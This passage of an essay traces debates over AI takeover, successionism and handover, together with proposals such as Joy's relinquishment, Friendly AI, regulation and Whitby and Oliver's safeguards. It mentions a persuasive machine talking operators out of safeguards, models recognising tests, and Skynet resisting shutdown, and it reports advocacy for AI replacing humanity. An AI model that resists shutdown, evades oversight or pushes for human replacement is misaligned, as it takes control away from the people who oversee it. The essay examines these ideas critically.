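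People can oppose machine rule without believing that machines matter less than humans. Someone who refuses to give up their house to a stranger who would enjoy it more is not treating the stranger as inferior. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a related point in his 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who wanted to manage human affairs. He thought people could resist them without believing that humans were the most important beings in the universe, and that the remaining question was whose side one was on.

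Loyalty to one's own kind is a weak defence of human control on its own, since racists appeal to it as well. The right to self-government is a better defence. Colonial rule was wrong even where the colonisers governed competently, and the objection to it does not depend on anyone's race or species. By the same argument, if machines became conscious persons, humans would not be entitled to rule them just for being human.

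### What a successor would need

If people died out peacefully because they stopped having children, and machines took their place, whether this was a loss would depend partly on whether the machines were conscious. Searle's claim that robots could not be conscious therefore matters more here than it did to whether they could take control. If he was right, the machines might fill the galaxy with science and symphonies that nobody would be there to enjoy. De Garis answered such doubts by pointing out that nature already assembles molecules into conscious babies, so engineers could copy the process. That is a good reason to think people could build something conscious, but it does not show that a computer running a program would be conscious. There is still no agreed test for consciousness.

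The successors would also need to share enough human values. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky imagined minds with nearly all human values but no dislike of boredom. They might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. They would be conscious, and perhaps happy, but most people would think something had gone badly wrong.

Continuity with particular people seems less important. Our great-grandchildren will not be us, but hardly anyone thinks this makes their lives worthless. Continuity still matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to have Moravec's operation, and killing living people would wrong them however good their successors were.

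Even if machines were conscious and had admirable values, they would not need to replace everyone. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a LessWrong post about the ideology, imagined a splendid new kind of forest and would gladly let it replace many poorer forests, but not every forest on earth, because variety is valuable too. An admirer of machine minds could want people to survive for the same reason.

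### Successors and handovers, 2025–2026

The Cosmist position now has supporters, whom journalists call AI successionists. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a 2026 Vox article by Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. It was about how to create a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI should remain a tool, the organiser, Dan Faggella, told him that most people in the room disagreed. According to Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Faggella believes that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once held a similar view but no longer does.

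Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it, according to Truthdig. The second claim does not follow from the first, since it makes sense to see a doctor even though death is inevitable. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such beliefs spread because they relieve people's distress about the dangers of AI, which may be so but would not make the beliefs false.

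Some people who reject replacement by AI still want humanity to become something else. When an interviewer asked the investor Peter Thiel in 2025 whether he would prefer the human race to endure, he hesitated, then said yes and added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, compares this ambition with twentieth-century eugenics. Bostrom had already answered that comparison by condemning coercive eugenics and insisting that individuals should choose for themselves. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the new label, which focuses attention on those who favor replacement by AI, hides how many technologists want posthumans to replace our species, provided that the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. De Garis called the first group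 Cosmists and the second Cyborgs.

In an October 2026 post, Musk, who had defended humanity in the argument with Page, called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system, hands over to it, and then has nothing left to do. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Musk did not say that people should disappear.

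A larger dispute concerns "handover", in which people survive but let an AI direct their future. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a developer at a large AI company who did not want handover but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. The blogger Scott Alexander would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned with them. Teslo asks how anyone could be sure of that alignment, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover.

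Handing control to machines raises a serious problem of consent. A worldwide vote could perhaps authorise it for the people alive at the time, but their grandchildren would have had no say. Constitutions also bind people who never voted for them, but later generations can amend them. A handover would likewise be much easier to justify if people could reverse it. An AI that really shared human values might itself insist that the handover be reversible, since many people value deciding things for themselves even when they decide badly.

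Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejected handover in late November 2026. The blogger Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's own writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. He considers every alternative he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence.

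## What opponents and their critics proposed

In 2000, Joy proposed not building superintelligence. Most of the people who argued with him, including several who shared his fears, thought this could not work. They proposed treaties, regulation, machines with safe goals, safeguards against a takeover, and merging with the machines. Each suits some of the dangers better than others.

| Proposal | Danger it answers best | Danger it leaves |
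|---|---|---|
| Joy: relinquishment | Self-copying machines and accidents | Countries or groups that refuse to stop |
| Warwick: anti-proliferation treaty | Intelligent weapons spreading to more countries | Machines in countries that already have them |
| Warwick and Kurzweil: merging with machines | People falling behind | Loss of humanity; people who do not merge |
| Kurzweil: narrower relinquishment | Runaway nanomachines | Superintelligence |
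| Hibbard: regulation of machine motives | Machines serving a small elite | Goals that regulators cannot check |
| Yudkowsky: Friendly AI | Badly chosen goals | People no longer deciding their own future |
| Whitby and Oliver: safeguards | Machines seizing power | People approving whatever machines suggest |

None of these would support people whose work had lost its value, which was the purpose of Moravec's tax on robot companies.

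### Joy's relinquishment

Joy considered two alternatives to relinquishment. The first was for people to spread into space before disaster struck, but he asked who would take responsibility for everyone left behind, and he thought the same dangers would probably follow the colonists. The second was to build shields. Drexler had suggested using nanotechnology to build a kind of immune system that would defend the living world against dangerous replicators. Joy answered that it might attack the living world itself, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He concluded that people had to limit the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

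His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. The reasoning, according to Joy, was that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so the United States would be safer if it never made them. Governments extended the idea in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

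Joy admitted that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would be harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that instruments can measure, but forbidden work in a commercial laboratory might look much like permitted work. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as buildings. He expected strong resistance because inspections would threaten people's privacy and companies' trade secrets, and he suggested new intellectual property protections to make this openness more acceptable. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even if doing so seriously harmed them personally.

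The two conventions are a mixed precedent. The chemical convention has inspectors, and its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining. The biological convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people to work on biological weapons after signing it. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly to protect companies' confidential information, the difficulty Joy had foreseen.

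A country with nuclear weapons also lost little by giving up biological ones, whereas giving up robotics or nanotechnology would mean sacrificing much more. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that research on engineered treatments had stopped because somebody might misuse it. Joy accepted that the technologies could do great good, but thought people should give up some of that good to avoid a high risk of total destruction.

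The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to forgo. In a reply excerpted by the Foresight Institute, he pointed out that people still cannot say whether cars have been good or bad on balance, yet Joy wanted them to judge technologies in advance. This is a good argument against banning technologies for their overall effect on society. It is weaker against Joy, who needed to identify only those that might end humanity. Societies can regulate cars after seeing their effects, but they could not correct the mistake of allowing a technology that ended humanity.

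### Would only the law-abiding stop?

Kurzweil argued that broad bans would drive research underground and give terrorists and other irresponsible people "a monopoly on deadly expertise". Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, observed in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that nuclear weapons had spread even though they are frightening and relatively easy to detect. He called relinquishment a utopian fantasy and thought that enforcing it by coercion would create a dystopia.

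Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of the word "we". He argued that if humanity were united enough to give up AI, it could more easily end world hunger. He suggested that advocates first try giving up nuclear weapons everywhere, since those have few or no civilian uses. Even if most governments banned AI, he argued, computers would keep improving, which would put AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement".

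He also thought that fear led people to compare risks badly. In his example, one policy has a 95 per cent chance of leading to a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe and a 5 per cent chance of eliminating the risk. The other carries a 20 per cent risk. The first sounds attractive because it offers some hope of complete safety, but its total risk is 85.5 per cent. If a failed ban meant a 90 per cent risk and careful development a 20 per cent risk, a ban would be safer only if it had more than a 78 per cent chance of working.

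The result depends heavily on how safe careful development is. If careful development carried a risk of 80 per cent instead of 20, a ban would need only about an 11 per cent chance of working. Yudkowsky's case against Joy therefore required confidence that somebody could build a safe superintelligence, as well as doubt that everybody would stop.

The Soviet weapons programme shows that cheating is a serious problem, but a ban could still do more than change who builds the machine. Outlaws would lose much of the money, staff and published research that law-abiding people had supplied. They might need many more years, and others could use that time to make AI safe or find the outlaws.

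How easily people can cheat also depends on how much equipment the work takes. Hibbard predicted in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on researchers' $5,000 desktops. He was right, as the leading models of 2026 need huge data centres that use as much electricity as a town and contain chips that very few companies can make. Inspectors could find these data centres more easily than a laboratory growing bacteria.

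But this advantage may not last. If training a dangerous system takes 100,000 advanced chips when a ban begins, and better methods halve that number every year, then after ten years it would take about 98 chips, few enough to fit in an ordinary office building. A ban on large training projects could delay a dangerous system, but to keep working it would also have to limit the sale of chips and perhaps research into better methods. Limiting research is close to Joy's limit on knowledge, and it would be the hardest part to enforce.

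### Warwick's treaty and his implants

In *March of the Machines*, Warwick (1997) called for an anti-proliferation treaty, which he thought was urgently needed. His newspaper summary, published the day after the book, did not mention the treaty. Treaties suit his fear of automated war better than most of the other fears, because no country wants to switch off its defences while its enemy's are running. But the best-known agreement of this kind, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, mainly stopped more countries from getting the bomb, and the five it recognised as nuclear powers kept theirs. A similar treaty on intelligent machines would leave the most dangerous rivalry in place unless it also limited the leading countries.

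Warwick had suggested another remedy before the book. In September 1995, *Machines 'could take over planet'* (Connor, 1995) reported his warning that people would be left behind unless they found "ways of clipping extra power on to our brains". By 1999 this was his main hope. He told Salon in *Professor cyborg* (1999) that machine intelligence had to be connected to the human brain in some way, and that it was "a race against time".

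His first implant, in August 1998, fell far short of that. It was a glass capsule in his arm that identified him to sensors at his university, so that doors opened, lights came on and his computer greeted him. He wore it for nine days. He next planned to connect his nerves to a computer, and did so in 2002. Brain implants have since let paralysed people control computers and robotic arms, but this restores lost abilities and does not enable anyone to match a superintelligence.

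Even if implants worked as Warwick hoped, they might not preserve human control. He told Salon that people who link their brains to computers become something different, and that their "values and judgment will change". A person whose values came from the machine would do little to restrain it. Kurzweil, who also hoped people would merge with machines, could reply that people change their values throughout life without losing themselves. That is true when they can reflect on a change and reject it, but an implant might change the judgement they would use to do so.

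Hibbard worried that people who moved their minds into superior machines would keep their human selfishness and use their new intelligence against everyone else. He proposed allowing the transfer only if they accepted modified values that favoured the long-term happiness of all humans. This condition would protect people who did not transfer, but it would also let a government decide what people may care about.

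### Kurzweil's narrower relinquishment

Kurzweil accepted relinquishment if it was "fine-grained", meaning that engineers would give up particular designs but keep the rest of a field. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which machines do not carry the instructions for copying themselves. They must get them from a secure central server, and they stop copying if the server stops sending. Regulators, police surveillance and technical defences would provide further protection.

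These rules fit runaway nanomachines well, because industry doesn't need machines that can replicate in the wild. Kurzweil offered nothing as precise for superintelligence, which is useful and dangerous because of the same ability. He quoted Kaczynski's claim that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, and agreed that the benefits and risks are deeply entangled. A narrow ban achieves less as they become more entangled.

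Kurzweil found the record of computer viruses reassuring. He estimated that they did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks did good, and he expected people to respond far more vigorously to a threat that could kill them. But defences against viruses improved because engineers could study each attack and repair the damage, and that method fails if the first serious attack succeeds completely.

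### Regulating what machines want

Hibbard looked for a middle way between a ban and no regulation. He agreed with Joy's critics that the benefits of intelligent machines would be hard to resist and that secret projects would become harder for governments to detect. He added that superintelligent machines built under regulation would be good at finding illegal ones, so building them openly was safer than waiting to be surprised by an illegal one. He did want to ban intelligent weapons, and cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons as precedents.

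Hibbard wanted governments to regulate the machines' motives. He argued that their values should serve the long-term well-being of all humans, giving the most weight to the least happy. He thought regulation would require a broad public movement, like those for consumer safety and the environment, because special interests usually decide policy when the public does not care. Governments would also fund approved research, to help it outcompete outlaw projects, and use treaties to spread the rules and the benefits.

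Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about regulation. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to make AI safe. Hibbard replied in 2003 that corporations and governments, not researchers, would set the values of the largest AIs. Corporations would give them the goal of profit, and governments would give them the goal of political and military power. He argued that only regulation with an agency to enforce it could make these organisations protect everyone else.

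Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world and that the real danger was that someone would do it by accident. He argued that nobody yet knew how to give an AI the values they wanted, so people fighting over which values to choose were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He said he could not write rules that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood the problem well enough to write the rules themselves.

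He had also argued that inspectors could not check whether a machine was friendly. He compared a law requiring friendliness to one requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code in well-separated parts. A programmer who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He thought politicians would probably choose rules they could understand, such as unbreakable versions of Asimov's laws, and that these would not work.

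Hibbard thought such arguments showed contempt for democracy, and he drafted an enforceable regulation when the Singularity Institute asked him for one. He was right about who would build the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky was right that a regulator cannot yet determine a machine's motives, and this is harder now because recent models tend to recognise tests. These points are compatible, because if nobody knows how to choose an AI's goals reliably, that is a reason to stop companies from deploying powerful AI.

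Governments have since regulated developers' conduct more than machines' goals. In August 2025, for example, the European Union began requiring the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Regulators can inspect conduct more easily than goals, but a company can follow every required procedure and still build a machine with the wrong goals.

### Friendly AI and the Singularity Institute

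Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to bring about superintelligence sooner. Within months he began to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be good, and the institute turned to Friendly AI. He called its strategy "selective support", which meant choosing the technology that should come first and speeding it up, rather than trying to stop dangerous ones. Selective support could do some good with only a few supporters, while Joy's plan needed nearly everyone to take part.

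He thought AI should come before advanced nanotechnology because AI is the only such technology that can have a conscience. A Friendly AI could do more to prevent a nanotechnology disaster than safe nanotechnology could do to prevent an AI disaster. He also expected that making an AI friendly would take no more than about a tenth of the programming effort needed for the rest of it, so careless projects would gain little by skipping this work. This would no longer hold if computing power became so plentiful that people could build AI without understanding it. In that case, he wrote, humanity might survive ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

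The New Atlantis objected that programmers who wanted to guarantee ethical behaviour would first have to solve all of ethics, which philosophers have not managed in over two thousand years. Yudkowsky claimed only that trying to build Friendly AI was safer than the alternatives, and he wanted a machine that could improve its morality as people do. Programmers do not need to settle every moral dilemma to know that killing everyone is wrong. The New Atlantis was right, however, that a very powerful machine would often have to choose between things people value, and someone might disagree with each choice.

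Friendly AI would not necessarily keep people in control either. Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI would probably become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the solar system. It would let people live as they liked but step in if anyone tried to attack or torture others. He did not think it would need to be intrusive, and he left the decision to become a Sysop to the AI, which might conclude that it was a bad idea. Even so, a Sysop would be machine supremacy, and people who valued self-government would have reason to oppose it.

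### Motive, means and opportunity

Whitby and Oliver (2000) worried about bans on AI research as well as about machines taking control. They noted in their introduction that people were already citing the dangers of a takeover to argue for restricting or prohibiting the research, and they aimed to show that less drastic measures would be enough.

*How To Avoid A Robot Takeover* treats the problem as "theoretical crime prevention". A criminal needs a motive, the means and an opportunity, so a takeover should fail if people remove any one of them. Ethical programming addresses the motive. Failsafes limit the means, as do "buddy systems", in which machines or people presumably check one another. Leaving final decisions to humans and keeping intelligent machines from becoming ubiquitous reduce the opportunity. It also recommends that researchers open their work to public scrutiny.

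If each of the three barriers had a one in ten chance of failing, and they failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be one in a thousand. This is an advantage over Friendly AI, which depends mainly on getting the goals right. But a machine that sought power and was good at persuasion might talk its operators into giving it means and opportunity. The barriers would then tend to fail together, and the risk could be much closer to one in ten than to one in a thousand.

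Human arbiters provide little protection if they approve nearly everything, as most users of Claude Code did. Whitby and Oliver could reply that people should decide fewer, more important questions, and that engineers should slow machines down where necessary. Both would take time and money, so a company or army in a race might drop these safeguards first.

### How safe goals became a research field

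For years after 2009, the idea of designing safe goals spread much faster than the idea of stopping development. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 and concentrated on the mathematics of goals and decisions. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the problem to a much larger audience. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for grants. In 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI and several universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned broad fears into experiments on existing systems. One problem was how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when it had not been told to avoid it.

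The following year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked better. This method, which companies later used to train chatbots, is closer to Hibbard's proposal than to Yudkowsky's. By the early 2020s the leading companies had their own safety teams, and in 2023 the British and American governments set up institutes to test advanced models.

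Safety research was easier to support than a ban because it threatened nobody's work. Companies could hire safety researchers and keep building, and the researchers needed access to the companies' models. Many people also thought dangerous AI was decades away, which made a ban seem premature. But safety research may have hastened the development of dangerous AI, because it was difficult to support only safe AI when the money and talent drawn to the subject could also speed up AI in general. DeepMind's founders, for example, met their early investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's annual conference.

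### The return of the ban

The call to stop returned after ChatGPT showed the public how quickly AI was advancing. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed, but the leading companies did not pause. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority but did not ask them to stop.

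On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports building it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and counted over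 50,000 names. The organisers' page has since shown at least 71,390.

This demand is much narrower than Joy's. It covers one kind of machine instead of three fields of technology, so Kurzweil's cancer patients could still benefit from less powerful AI, and it says when the ban could end. The condition about public support addresses the Terrans' complaint that a few builders would gamble with everyone's lives. But the statement does not say who would judge whether a consensus existed, or how inspectors would recognise a superintelligence before it was finished.

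Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have tried to answer the practical questions by drafting an international agreement that would limit the computing power used for training and could postpone superintelligence for decades. Yudkowsky, who founded the institute's predecessor, had dismissed relinquishment as impossible, but by 2023 he was calling for a worldwide halt. He had come to think that researchers were nowhere near knowing how to build a friendly superintelligence. By his earlier method of comparing risks, that makes even an unreliable ban worth attempting.

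A ban on superintelligence would not stop people from becoming dependent on weaker machines, or owners from replacing workers with them. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a broader *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which opposes replacing humans in more and more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. The 2025 statement notes that many leading companies openly aim to build superintelligence within a decade. In late 2026 these companies were still releasing more capable models, and Anthropic's were improving faster than before.

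## How the press, films and conferences presented the danger

### Joy's essay in the news

*Wired* put its April 2000 issue on sale on Monday 13 March, and Joy's essay was national news the same day. In *The New York Times*, Markoff (2000) called Joy "an unlikely prophet". Such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, but Joy had helped build the industry he was criticising. According to *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, a short article about the publicity, he had appeared on seven radio and television outlets by that Friday, including CNN, Fox News and *Good Morning America*.

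Much of the interest was in Joy himself. Cisler (2000), in *Bill Joy on the threats of technology*, recommended the essay to a mailing list because of Joy's credentials, but noted that others had said the same things. Some newspapers compared Joy with Einstein, who had written to President Roosevelt in 1939 about the possibility of an atomic bomb. In *Bill Joy*, a message to a transhumanist mailing list, Fehlinger (2000) found this comparison irritating and self-important, but admitted to having read only the press coverage of the essay. The writer Virginia Postrel was harsher in *Joy, to the World*, calling the essay a "childish manifesto" and crediting its success to *Wired*'s "hype machine".

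Many readers also learned early on that Joy had quoted the Unabomber. *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, in the British technology news site The Register, complained that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had "pounced" on the Kaczynski extract, although Joy's thesis was about the risks of future technology. Even Markoff's careful story changed the meaning slightly. He quoted Joy as seeing "some merit in the reasoning" but left out the next four words, "in this single passage". The omission could make Joy seem to agree with the bomber's whole manifesto rather than with a few paragraphs about dependence on machines. Later that year, Kilty (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, took the manifesto to be a good expression of Joy's own concerns and began a rebuttal with the idea that people would drift into dependence on machines.

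Joy was partly responsible for this. He put the passage near the start of his essay and named its author only afterwards, so that readers would be as shocked as he had been. The device was memorable, but the passage doesn't mention self-copying machines, which Joy feared most.

The press also tended to reduce Joy's three technologies to one. Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) opened by asking whether innovation was laying the foundation for "machines to take over the world". In the interview that followed, Joy talked mainly about "crazy people" designing diseases on home computers. He thought companies with dangerous technology would be difficult to manage, but giving such power to everyone in the world was inconceivable. Readers who knew only the introduction would have expected him to fear robots rather than what people would do with machines.

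Joy's colleagues were less excited than the reporters. Chaudhry (2000), in *Valley to Bill Joy*, found Silicon Valley sceptical and quoted the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, who said it was premature to abandon a market system that had worked well so far. Joy thought that "ordinary people" understood the point better than the industry did. He told Salon that he had sent the essay to a few hundred senior people at Sun and received about 25 replies, all supportive, though he acknowledged that some who didn't reply might have disagreed. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, reported under the heading "Star Trek or Terminator?" that by October Joy was giving talks or publishing follow-up articles at least once a week.

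### Hofstadter's symposium at Stanford

On 1 April 2000, less than three weeks after the essay appeared, Joy debated its subject in public at Stanford University. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had organised the free symposium, titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The computer pioneer Doug Engelbart forwarded the announcement to a mailing list, with a note in which the head of the Foresight Institute told people to expect many reporters and keep the tone friendly. The organisers insisted that Kurzweil's and Moravec's recent books were "not the works of crackpots" (Engelbart 2000, *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*). One audience member estimated the crowd at 700 to 800, while Salon put it at about 1,000.

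Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, were the main speakers. Merkle, Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, the radio astronomer Frank Drake, and John Koza, inventor of a method of evolving computer programs, joined them on the panel. Hofstadter began by distinguishing two routes to destruction, according to Craig Kaplan's notes, which Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000) reproduces in part. Intelligent machines take over the earth and perhaps eliminate people on the "High IQ" route, while grey goo consumes everything on the "Low IQ" route. Reporters often treated the two as the same danger.

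The speakers disagreed about how quickly machine intelligence would come. Kurzweil predicted that by 2050 a $1,000 computer would be at least as powerful as all human brains combined. Holland answered that software was improving far more slowly than hardware, and that a lizard deals with harder problems than a chess player does. Koza estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and reported that his evolved programs began to produce results comparable with people's when they were given as much computation as a brain does in one to three seconds. A computer of the time doing a billion operations a second would have needed about twelve days to do what the brain does in one second.

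They also argued about relinquishment. Joy and Moravec agreed that people could develop the new technologies cheaply and without rare materials. Joy concluded that society had to stop the technologies before they spread, while Moravec concluded that nobody could stop them. Merkle added that technology saves lives and that "bad guys" would get it anyway. Holland pointed to the regulatory bodies that had developed around nuclear weapons, and thought the priority was to avoid mistakes too big to recover from. Kelly thought people should train their machines to be good citizens. He expected that humans would be freer as a result and would not be replaced.

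Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an attendee's account of the event, says Kurzweil read out an invented press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software because it might do harm. Everyone laughed except Joy. About half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that completely unrestrained development was probably naive. Joy also asked Merkle whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, which matters a great deal in judging whether defences could keep up, but Merkle avoided the question.

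Nobody on the panel doubted that intelligent machines were possible. According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, Hofstadter admitted that this was partly his own doing, because he had invited no "serious naysayers". He wanted to discuss what would follow from such machines, and a debate with someone like Searle about whether computers can think would have taken up the afternoon. But anyone who watched the recording advertised in Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* could easily have mistaken the panel's agreement for evidence that experts in general agreed.

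Hofstadter has become more worried since. He told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that humanity was "playing with fire" with AI. In about 1993 he wrote an essay asking whether our successors in 2493 would count as "we". He later changed the date to 2093, and in 2025 he wondered whether to make it 2033.

### Doubters at Carnegie Mellon

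On 19 October 2000, Carnegie Mellon University opened a new computer centre with a conference on life in 2050. Kurzweil and Moravec spoke again, and Joy took part through a recorded interview to which people could type questions. Two computer scientists expressed some of the doubt that had been missing. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) described most of the panel as "true believers" and asked whether the future would be *The Jetsons*, a cartoon about a cheerful family with a robot maid, or *Terminator 2*.

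Raj Reddy, the founder of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, said that none of Joy's, Kurzweil's or Moravec's predictions would come true, because society would not spend billions of dollars on robots that exceed human abilities. Companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, much of it in the open hope of surpassing people, so his objection has failed.

David Gelernter of Yale, whom Kaczynski had injured, rejected the comparison between a mind and a program. People can move software from one computer to another, he said, but one person's mind cannot run on another person's brain. He thought no computer would think until it could reproduce the whole range of human mental life, including emotions and dreams. This is a reasonable objection to Moravec's plan to copy minds, but a weaker objection to the idea that machines could take control, since a machine could outperform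 people at planning and invention without dreaming.

The magazine wrote that nobody at the conference had considered that truly intelligent machines might never arrive, although it then reported both men's objections. It was more accurate in recalling that one of the speakers, the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon, had predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985.

### Warwick and the AI society

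In Britain, Warwick was the public figure most associated with the danger. The implant he wore in 1998 made headlines, and *The Guardian* called it "a stunt in cybernetics". When he planned matching implants for himself and his wife, tabloids wrote about a "love chip". One of his small wheeled robots earned an entry in the *Guinness Book of World Records* for training another robot in Buffalo, New York, over the Internet. Warwick laughed about the entry and told Salon he had no idea why the editors had included it. Salon began its 1999 profile of him with the plot of *The Matrix* and presented his forecast as the real version of the film.

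The Royal Institution then chose Warwick to give its Christmas Lectures for 2000, a series of science talks for children shown on national television. On 21 December the committee of Britain's largest and oldest AI society protested in *Times Higher Education*. *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, which Colton (2000) wrote on the committee's behalf, compared Warwick to an astrologer. It said that "computologers" draw on computer science to predict the future, as astrologers draw on astronomy. Colton also called the physicist Roger Penrose a computologer, though Penrose had argued that computers would never be intelligent.

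The committee made a good case against the implant. A badge on Warwick's shirt would have opened the same doors, and calling him a cyborg trivialised devices such as pacemakers. Its case against his forecast was weaker. Colton wrote that most AI researchers did not share it, which was probably true, but gave no figures and did not answer Warwick's argument that intelligence brings power. The committee also said that AI researchers refrained from predicting the field's long-term future, a modest position that left such predictions to the people the committee was complaining about.

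Researchers had reasons to fear such publicity. It gave the public a false picture of their work, which in 2000 consisted of tasks like proving theorems, harmonising melodies and finding the structures of proteins. False expectations had hurt them before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI had not fulfilled its promises, and the field lost much of its funding.

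Whitby and Oliver had also worried that frightened people might demand legal limits on research, and Joy was asking for something similar on national television. The biochemist Paul Berg later advised scientists, in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), to talk to the public before alarm became fixed opposition, as it had with genetically modified food. AI researchers had an obvious interest in calling the danger small, since limits would have applied to them. That does not show they were wrong, but it is a reason to ask for their arguments as well as their assurances.

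### What the films supplied

Colton complained that takeover stories had always sold well, "from War of the Worlds to Terminator". The invaders in *The War of the Worlds* come from Mars. Film-makers replaced the Martians with machines but kept much of the plot, in which an enemy with a will of its own attacks and a band of humans fights back.

James Cameron's first two *Terminator* films (1984 and 1991) contain more of the written arguments than critics usually acknowledged. The American military gives control of its weapons to Skynet, a computer network, because it performs better than people. Skynet learns rapidly and becomes self-aware. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it launches nuclear missiles at Russia so that the Russians will retaliate against its enemies at home. This is close to Warwick's fear of automated defences, and Skynet resists being switched off as Omohundro's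 chess robot would. Cameron added the long war afterwards, fought by metal skeletons with guns. The war gives the audience something to watch and the humans a chance of winning, though few of the written arguments offered either.

In *The Matrix* (1999), by the Wachowskis, people have already lost a war against the machines, which keep them asleep in pods, use their bodies as a source of power and occupy their minds with a simulation of ordinary life. The power scheme makes little sense as engineering, because a resting adult gives off only about 100 watts, all of it from food, and the machines would get more energy by burning the food. The film also reverses the prediction of Moravec and Kaczynski, who thought that people would become useless to the machines or to the machines' owners. The film's machines depend on people, who could use that dependence to bargain if they were awake.

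Agent Smith, a program and one of the film's villains, makes two of the written arguments in a single scene. He compares humanity to a disease, much as de Garis imagined artilects regarding people as pests. He also says that once machines started thinking for people, civilisation belonged to the machines, which is the argument about dependence. But the plot does not show people handing over their decisions, and a viewer could easily forget the remark amid the action scenes.

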